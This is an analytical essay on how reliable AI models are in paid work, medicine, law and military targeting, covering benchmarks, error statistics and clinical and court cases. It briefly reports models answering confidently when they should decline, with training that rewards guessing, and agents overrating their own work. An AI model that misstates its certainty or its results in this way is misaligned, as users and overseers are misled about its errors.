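A language model's repeated attempts at a task are often not independent, because every attempt uses the same network and a gap in its training affects all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, a test in which a model works out what a program does without its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, whereas four independent attempts would have solved 96%. There were probably many tasks that Sol could hardly ever solve, so repeating them achieved little. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, which still left about 40 times as many tasks unsolved as four independent attempts would have.

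Where every output has to be right, dependence instead makes errors bunch together. The average number of errors stays the same, but a run with no errors becomes more likely and the bad runs become worse. Suppose all the insurer's errors come from one outdated list of policy terms. The model might process 19 batches of 1,000 claims without a mistake and then get 100 wrong in the twentieth. The error rate is still 0.5%, but anyone who had tested the model on only the first 19 batches would have thought it was perfect.

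Dependence also limits the popular remedy of asking the model the same question several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is independently right 90% of the time, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. But if the model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer all three times. Consistency, or how often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question, is therefore no proof of correctness. Inconsistent answers are still a warning, as the tests on simulated nuclear crises described later will show.

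### How much testing a claim of safety needs

A demonstration can prove that a model is able to do a task. Reliability is how often the model does the task correctly over many attempts and under different conditions, so measuring it requires counting errors.

The hardest case to interpret is a test with no errors. If the true error rate is e, a model gets through n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − e)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of e at which this probability falls to 5%:

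(1 − e)^n = 0.05, so e ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A model that makes no errors in 100 trials could still have an error rate as high as 3%. To show that a model makes fewer than one error in 10,000 decisions, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without an error. If one error turns up, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total. If each trial takes ten minutes to check, checking 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

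The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of one another. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for trials that come in groups:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. Suppose a tester uses 30,000 aerial photographs, 1,000 from each of 30 places, and ρ is 0.1. The photographs are then worth only about 300 independent trials, and a perfect score leaves an upper bound of 1% instead of 0.01%.

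Statistical methods can't correct for two further problems. An opponent who learns how a detector works can change his vehicles so that past trials no longer resemble the next case. And if the developer replaces the model, the earlier trials tested a different product from the one now in use.

### A rule for delegation

Error rates matter because of what the errors cost. A simple rule is to delegate a task to a model if

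G + C + e · u · L < H + h · L

On the left, G is the cost of producing an output with the model, including correcting any errors found. C is the cost of checking, e is the share of outputs that contain a serious error, u is the share of those errors that the checker misses, and L is the loss from each serious error that gets through. On the right, H is the cost of having a person do the work, and h is the share of that person's outputs in which a serious error gets through.

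In the previous section's budget for a commercial, generation, writing and editing cost about $8,000, and the legal check and the review of the takes cost $3,400. The other figures in this paragraph are invented for illustration. Suppose one generated commercial in five contains a serious error, such as a wrong price or a false claim about the product, and reviewers miss one in ten of these errors. Suppose also that withdrawing and replacing a faulty commercial costs $100,000, and that a filmed version costs $60,000 and has a serious error 1% of the time.

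| Method | Production | Checking | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated and checked | $8,000 | $3,400 | 0.2 × 0.1 × $100,000 = $2,000 | $13,400 |
| Generated, not checked | $8,000 | $0 | 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Filmed | $60,000 | included | 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 | $61,000 |

Checking is worthwhile because it costs $3,400 and prevents $18,000 of expected losses. Delegation remains the better choice until the loss from a faulty commercial reaches almost $5 million. The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, so an advertiser can use the rule with rough estimates.

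It becomes less useful as L grows. Suppose a model saves $1,000 on each decision and an uncaught error costs $10 million. The model is then worth using only if its rate of uncaught errors exceeds the person's by no more than one in 10,000. Measuring a difference that small takes tens of thousands of realistic trials, so the user doesn't have the number needed to decide.

When the loss is a death, there is no agreed value for L. Governments do put a price on a statistical life, for example to decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. This is defensible when a small risk is spread over a large population that also benefits from the roads. A family that dies in a mistaken air strike bears the whole loss and gets none of the benefit. The rule would also allow any harm if the saving were big enough, but the principle of distinction makes no exception for savings.

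### What the tests of paid work measure

The Remote Labor Index is one of the most demanding tests of whether a model can do a whole job. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects for it, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The work includes architecture, animation, audio editing, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was about $633.

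An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare each project with what the professional delivered. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data retrieval.

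By late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, with 21.25%. GPT-6 Astra had 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 had 17.92%. The top two differ by one project out of 240, and each score has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way, so the ranking is not a sound basis for choosing between those two.

Part of the improvement comes from the test's more generous conditions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. These agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until approving it. A business could buy all of this too, so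 the higher scores are still realistic.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers kept only projects with good finished work, which automatically set the human success rate at 100%. Freelancers sometimes miss deadlines or deliver unusable work, and the index doesn't measure how often.

Even a 21% success rate can be useful if a client tries the model first and hires a person when it fails. This pays off if

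p · H > G + C

With p = 0.2125, the expected saving is about $134 on a project of average price and $42 on one of median price. If the model costs $50 and a check costs $14 (evaluators' average of 11.4 minutes, at $75 an hour), the client gains on the average project and loses on the median one.

That estimate of the checking cost is optimistic, because the evaluators had a finished professional version to compare with the agent's, and an ordinary client doesn't. Some faults are also easy to miss. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a rendering. It supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

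Replacing the human evaluators with software doesn't solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on older models matched the human one. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge ranked the models fairly well, so it is useful for choosing between them, but it overstated how much work a client can delegate by a factor of two to three.

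Results look far better on OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that the best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* put that share at 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

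GPT-5.5 therefore matched professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test and on 6% of the projects in the other. The results differ partly because GDPval has more documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit language models, while many freelance projects require operating 3D or video software. The GDPval score also doesn't measure reliability, because a report can win the comparison by being better written and still contain a wrong number, and a report that loses may be usable.

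Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval and converts the comparisons into ratings, as in chess. A model that is d points ahead should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The version Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June set human performance at 1,000 points. In July, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported a rating of 1,861 for Claude Opus 5, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. A rating of about 1,750 for Fable 5 implies it would beat the professional about 99% of the time. Yet in the same month, Fable 5 produced acceptable work on only 15.8% of the freelance projects. A high rating is evidently poor evidence of whether a client can use the work unchecked.

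Both tests also simplify the jobs they represent. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the tests to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. A high score wouldn't mean that a model can do the whole job, which includes finding out what the client wants and noticing when the brief is wrong.

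The tests are also too small to support strong claims about safety. Even a perfect score on GDPval's public set of 220 tasks would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.4%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies one run per task for its version of GDPval, so the rating doesn't measure whether a model that succeeded at a task would succeed again.

### Mostly right and entirely right

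A long task, like a commercial made of 15 shots, is entirely right only if every part is. Current results show that this is much harder than getting most of the parts right. In Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a leaderboard of 122 professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an average score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on questions about professional documents, and it met every criterion in 31% of its attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The spreadsheet test described earlier also requires the model to succeed on all five attempts. The average score is more useful to someone who will edit the output anyway, while the pass rate matters more to someone who plans to use it unedited.

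METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes reliability in terms of the length of a task. It measures how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and β determines how quickly success declines with length. METR calls h the 50% time horizon, and also calculates an 80% horizon. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. A headline about tasks that take two working days is therefore compatible with a model that is only trustworthy on very short ones.

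In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The method also doesn't apply to every kind of work. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to complete some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. They failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, so a user can't assume that short tasks are safe to delegate.

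### Why models state false things confidently

Errors are easier to catch if the model expresses doubt about them. Often it doesn't, partly because it draws each word at random, using probabilities the reader doesn't see. If the draw produces a sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, that sentence looks as certain as one naming Canberra.

Models are less reliable on rare facts. The training text may contain millions of sentences that give somebody's date of birth, but only one that gives the date for a particular minor official. The model learns the form of such sentences well but the official's date poorly, so it can produce a plausible but wrong date in the right form.

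Later training can reward guessing. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a wrong answer costs k points instead, answering pays only when

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 9, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Developers can therefore reduce confident errors by changing how they score answers, though heavy penalties for wrong answers will also make the model decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

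Artificial Analysis tests this behaviour with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. If, for example, each model answered 50 out of 100 questions correctly and gave no partial answers, Sol would get 46 wrong and decline four, so 48% of its answers would be false. Astra would get about 25 wrong and decline the rest, so about a third of its answers would be false. These proportions would be much lower in everyday use because the test questions are deliberately hard.

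OpenAI reports that Astra scored only 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for Sol. The benchmark seems to count false claims a model makes about its own capabilities, so the result doesn't contradict the 51%. Comparing hallucination rates requires knowing what each benchmark counts.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The hallucination rate doesn't measure this directly, because it records only whether the model answered, even if the answer was hedged, such as "probably 1962". But it does show that the best models still often answer when they should decline. In its work on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety similarly found that agents were usually too optimistic about their own work, so it added the second agent as a critic. Overconfidence is therefore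 still a problem in 2026, although the improvement from Sol to Astra shows that developers can reduce it.

A user can measure a model's calibration on a task by having it give a percentage confidence with each answer and then checking a few hundred answers. If 150 of the 200 answers marked "90%" are right, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points at that level. The percentages are useful even when they are wrong, as long as answers with higher percentages are right more often. The user can work out from the checked sample how often answers at each percentage are right, and send the doubtful ones to a person. This doesn't catch errors the model makes at its highest level of confidence, which the user can find only by also checking a random sample of those answers.

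### How fast reliability is rising

Defenders of wider delegation reply that figures like these soon go out of date, and the trend supports them. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 21.25% in a year. On GDPval, the share of comparisons lost by the best model fell from 52.4% to 15.1% in about seven months.

Progress also seems broad. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well models did on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that models mostly improved gradually and on many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in ability on narrow groups of tasks. If this pattern continues, a company that tests a model on its own work every few months should see the error rate fall in time to plan for it.

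The value of the improvement depends on which of the two formulas applies. The success rate on freelance projects grew 8.5-fold, which is the relevant measure for a client who can reject bad work. For someone who needs every output to be right, the relevant measure is the failure rate, which fell by less than a fifth, from 97.5% to 78.75%.

The failure rate on GDPval fell much faster, halving about every four months. If the rate of uncaught errors in some task started at 15% and also halved every four months, it would reach one in 10,000 after about three and a half years. This is a crude extrapolation, since losing a comparison isn't the same as making an error, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to remove. Even if it proved right, someone would still have to run the 30,000 trials to confirm that the model had reached that rate.

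Newer models are not better at everything. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a hallucination rate of 50% for that model on AA-Omniscience, 14 percentage points higher than an earlier Opus. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, which implies that Sol would win 56% of their comparisons. Astra may have done less work, since it took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 is 12 points ahead of Fable 5.1 at the same effort setting, a difference well within the margin of error. A company that switches to a new model because of its higher overall score may get worse results on the one task it uses the model for.

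Better models can also make checking harder. In the delegation rule, the expected loss depends on e · u, the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the checker misses. If a new model makes half as many errors but people miss twice the share, the expected loss stays the same. Corrupted files and eight-second videos are easy to reject, but it takes more effort to notice that a convincing picture of a bathroom doesn't match its 3D model. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Both would raise C, so checking may use up part of what a better model saves on production.

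## Medical and legal work, where mistakes harm people

Errors in medical and legal work can harm people's health, lose them money or make them lose a case. Both fields also have unusually good ways to find errors. A blood test can confirm a diagnosis, a phone call two weeks later can show whether the patient recovered, and anyone with a legal database can check whether a court decision exists. Some of the evidence about models in these fields therefore comes from real patients and lawsuits.

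Many people aren't waiting for that evidence. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on chatbots that tell patients how urgently they need care, cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

### The same medical cases with and without people

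Most tests of medical models give the model a complete written case. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ this way, then gave the same cases to 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote the ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers asked the adults to imagine being the patient, and randomly assigned them to use either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

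Two other studies tested a model during real patient care at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most patients there without a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had a tool called AI Consult with officers who didn't. Physicians looked for errors in their notes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested in a randomised trial whether patients did better with almost the same tool.

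| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, models alone | Three models, ten cases, 60 answers per model and case | The doctors' answers | A relevant condition in 94.9% of answers, the best course of action in 56.3% |
| Bean and colleagues, public with models | 1,298 adults (including the comparison group), same cases | Adults using their usual sources | A relevant condition in under 34.5%, the best course of action in under 44.2%; worse than the comparison group on conditions, no better on action |
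| Korom and colleagues | 106 clinicians, almost 40,000 visits | Clinicians without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinicians, 9,691 patients | Clinicians without the tool | Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without; no significant difference |

Members of the public who didn't use a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant medical condition compared with those who did. If a third of the model users named one, then about 47% of the comparison group did.

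### Why success on written cases did not carry over

Bean and colleagues examined the conversations to see where the right answer was lost. Given the full case, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with a participant, they did so only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Fewer than 35% of the participants' final answers included one. The models therefore lost some accuracy because they had less information, and the participants then failed to use about half of the correct suggestions they received.

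The first loss happens because patients don't know which facts matter. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A written case avoids this problem because a doctor has already selected and organized the facts.

The second loss happens because a patient has to choose among the model's suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. *CARE-Bench* describes a similar problem with advice on what to do. A chatbot's reply to a vague question about dizziness combined self-care advice, signs that would require urgent care and a request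 for more information. Each part was reasonable, but a worried reader might not know which to act on.

Small changes in wording also changed the model's advice. Two participants sent it very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. It correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

When a patient's account is incomplete, doctors ask questions, but models often fail to do this. Researchers at Dartmouth had six models draft replies to real messages from patients, according to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026). Sarah Preum, who co-led the study, said that clinicians usually ask when a pain started and how bad it is, while the models tend to go straight to its cause. The models also suggested treatments more readily than the clinicians did. *MentalHospital* (2026), which tested 12 models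 in simulated psychiatric consultations, found the same weakness. Human experts scored 4.25 for interviewing quality, compared with 3.72 for the best models, but the best models scored higher than the experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 to 2.54) and appropriateness of treatment (3.48 to 2.96).

Simulated patients don't adequately replace human participants in tests of medical chatbots. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also struggled with different cases than real people did. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore release one that fails with real ones.

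The models in this experiment date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models can do. A model designed to ask questions, such as Google's AMIE, might avoid much of the first loss. AMIE asks patients about their symptoms and history, suggests possible diagnoses and writes a summary for the doctor. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on a study in which 98 patients used it before an urgent appointment at a Boston hospital between April and November 2025. Clinicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. They recorded one invented statement and clarified something in five other cases.

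These results are encouraging but weak. None of the 98 conversations had to be stopped for safety, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group, took place at a single hospital and was funded by Google's parent company.

To be useful, a chatbot must also avoid overstating urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o recognised all 28 emergencies it received but chose the right level of urgency in only 42% of all 112 answers. Its errors tended to overstate the urgency. A chatbot that sends nearly everyone to hospital will miss few emergencies, but it will fill waiting rooms with people who don't need to be there.

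### A second opinion in the clinic

AI Consult avoids some of these difficulties because a trained person collects the facts. It works as follows:

1. The clinician types the patient's complaint, examination, tests, diagnosis or medication into the electronic record and moves on to the next field.
2. The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good and bad entries.
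3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green requires nothing. Yellow is a notice that the clinician may open. Red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
5. The clinician decides whether to change anything.

Choosing when to raise an alert took a lot of trial and error. Early versions gave red alerts for so many missing details of the patient's history that Penda had to relax the threshold. Penda also considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

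The tool reduced errors substantially but left most of them in place. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians would have found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 55% without it and 48% with it.

These numbers warrant caution. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians also judged each visit only from the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care.

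The randomised trial addressed the second problem by following patients for 14 days, after which an expert panel judged which treatments had failed. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients at each clinic, and one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. That interval corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

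The trial was inconclusive because failures were rarer than the researchers had expected. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The quality of the records improved again. With the tool, the odds that a reviewer found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

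Clinicians often disregarded good advice, which may have weakened the effect on patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. In the earlier study, Penda had responded to the same problem by coaching clinicians and telling each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The trial added no such incentives, so its result is probably closer to what a clinic would get by simply switching the tool on.

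### How invented citations reach a court

An American legal brief supports its arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Each citation lists the names of the parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year in a fixed format. A model can produce a citation in this format even when it has no suitable decision to cite. In The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the French lawyer Damien Charlotin explains that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether a citation is real is to check it.

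Invented citations end up in court filings when everyone expects someone else to check them. A partner at an Illinois law firm used ChatGPT to write part of a brief, and told the court that she had expected other partners to review her work. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that they did, but that the lead lawyer didn't consider checking cases part of his final review. The opposing lawyers discovered that a key case didn't exist. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. Lawyers at the firm, including the partner, had published articles warning about this mistake.

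In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misleading quotations.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. According to the vendor Vaquill, the list held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. It doesn't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated text, and it omits invented citations that no judge discussed. People without a lawyer accounted for most of the American cases, according to an October 2025 analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

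The most severe penalties go to lawyers who continue after a warning. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute in New York, the defendant's lawyer filed a motion in June 2025 that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain himself. His reply also appeared to be machine-written and contained another false citation, as did his next brief. At a hearing in August, he said he had found cases through an internet search and had AI review the brief three times, but he had never checked the citations himself.

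In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She wrote that she objected to a lawyer repeatedly filing false citations because he refused to verify them, not to the use of AI in legal research.

Looking up each citation in a legal database would have prevented this. At two minutes each, checking 60 citations takes two hours. Checking just ten at random in this brief would have caught at least one invented case about 95% of the time, but spot checks are less reliable when there are fewer errors. The Illinois lawyers said that only one of their 58 cited cases was invented, and a check of ten would have missed it 83% of the time. More AI review is a poor substitute, because a model without access to a case database has nothing to check the citations against.

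Looking up a case proves only that it exists. In the Illinois brief, the opposing lawyers found 14 places where the cited decision did not support the brief's claim, an error that can be found only by reading the decision. A 2026 change to one state's court rules covers both kinds of error by requiring filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

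Specialised legal research tools reduce the problem by searching a database of real decisions and giving the model the relevant passages before it answers. The model can still misread a passage or attach it to the wrong claim. The UNC library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. At the lower rate, if errors are independent, a memo that relies on ten answers has about an 84% chance of including at least one false one. The companies have updated their products since, so the current rates may be lower, but a lawyer can't assume so without a new test.

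### Which parts of the job people can delegate

Summaries and drafts are the most common uses, and the evidence for them is fairly good as long as a professional reads the result. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a randomised comparison of two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Both brought some relief from burnout, but their effect on documentation time was mixed and the notes still contained clinically significant inaccuracies. A doctor who was in the room can easily check and correct such a note from memory, which would be much harder for a colleague reading it a year later.

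Patients can benefit from summaries too. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026), patients who received a plain-language summary before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better interactions. This result doesn't establish that the summaries were correct or that patients made better decisions.

Results are more mixed for drafting replies to patients. The models in the Dartmouth study wrote with more empathy than busy doctors and were good at scheduling and prescription refills, where the right answer is in the patient's record. But their replies to medical questions contained enough errors and unnecessary diagnoses that some doctors in the study didn't want to use them. The study used models from 2025, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better.

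An imperfect model is well suited to giving second opinions because the person does the work first. If AI Consult misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without it. But a wrong alert could persuade a clinician to abandon a correct decision, and experiments described later show that doctors sometimes follow wrong advice. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice directly harmed a patient.

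None of these studies supports letting a model make a treatment choice that depends on what the patient values. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may be able to choose between surgery and regular monitoring. Surgery can cause incontinence, and monitoring means living with an untreated cancer, so two men with identical test results can reasonably choose differently. Physicians in the Penda study rated treatments for correctness and quality, and the psychiatric simulation measured whether treatments were appropriate. Neither study measured whether patients would have chosen those treatments. A model can explain the options, but it would have to ask about the patient's priorities before recommending one, and the models were bad at asking questions.

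Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit has the same difficulty. A client who cares only about the average financial result should accept an offer S if

S > p · D − c

where p is the chance of winning, D the likely award and c the remaining legal costs. With a 40% chance of winning $500,000 and costs of $80,000, going to trial is worth $120,000, so an offer of $150,000 is better. At a 50% chance, the trial is worth $170,000 and the client should refuse. A model can do this arithmetic, but the answer depends on an estimate that nobody can check afterwards, because a case that settles never produces a verdict. The client may also need the money now, or may care more about a public finding that the other side did wrong. The research tests and court decisions above concern citations and statements of law, so they provide no evidence that a model gives good advice on this.

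### The cost of not using a model

Refusing to use a model can also harm patients, especially where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Poor care matters as much as lack of access. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system but didn't get the right treatment in time.

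Michigan Public (2026) describes one infant at a Penda clinic. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credited AI Consult and said she would have missed the sound on any other day. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment.

One child's case is weak evidence of the average effect, but the tool costs so little that even a small benefit would justify using it. The model costs $0.04 per patient. If the trial's central estimate is right, using it for 1,000 patients would cost $40 and prevent five treatment failures, or $8 for each failure prevented. It would also save about $0.15 per patient on antibiotics, which more than covers the cost of the model, though not necessarily the cost of engineering and training. A clinic that waits for a statistically significant result may be giving up a real benefit to save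 very little money.

A treatment failure is usually not a death, and the trial recorded too few deaths to show that the tool saves lives. It was also too small to rule out rare serious harm. Penda's clinics are urban and private, with electronic records and regular audits. Clinics with lower standards might gain more from the tool, but many would first need electronic records and reliable internet access to run it. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that clinicians who rely on a tool for years may lose skills. Early signs at Penda were better. During the first study, the share of visits in which a clinician's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

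The case is weaker for a chatbot with no clinician involved. The adults in the Oxford experiment were better at identifying conditions without a chatbot, but they could search the internet. Even a mediocre chatbot might help someone who would otherwise get no advice, though the experiment did not test this.

People who can't afford a lawyer face a similar choice. Pfefferkorn isn't surprised that they turn to free or cheap AI tools, but considers it a scandal that these tools have damaged so many of their cases. Telling them to stop would leave many with no help. Free access to court decisions, with a tool that looks up every citation before they file, would remove invented cases at little cost. It would not catch real cases that the model has misread.

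## Tests of models on target images and simulated nuclear crises

In medicine and law, outsiders can find a model's mistakes by checking patients' outcomes and court decisions. Armed forces publish few such records, so outside researchers have tested commercial models on artificial battlefields, satellite photographs and simulated nuclear crises. These tests cover only the model's own answers, which in a real operation would normally pass through other software, officers and lawyers before an attack.

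### Drone scenes and the school in Minab

On 17 November 2026 Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests models for customers including parts of the US government, published "Frontier Models Have Few Guardrails Around Autonomous Weapons". According to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, Vals AI researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov created a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, villages, ambulances and military vehicles. They generated nearly 200 views of it from surveillance drones, bomber drones and kamikaze drones, which explode on their target. They asked models from eight companies to mark the military targets.

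Most models did so when the researchers simply asked, according to NDTV.

| Model | Answers that marked at least one target |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6% |

Vals measured whether the models would pick targets at all, not how many of the picks were correct. The scenes contained soldiers and vehicles that an army could lawfully attack, so a high percentage doesn't mean that a model made many mistakes.

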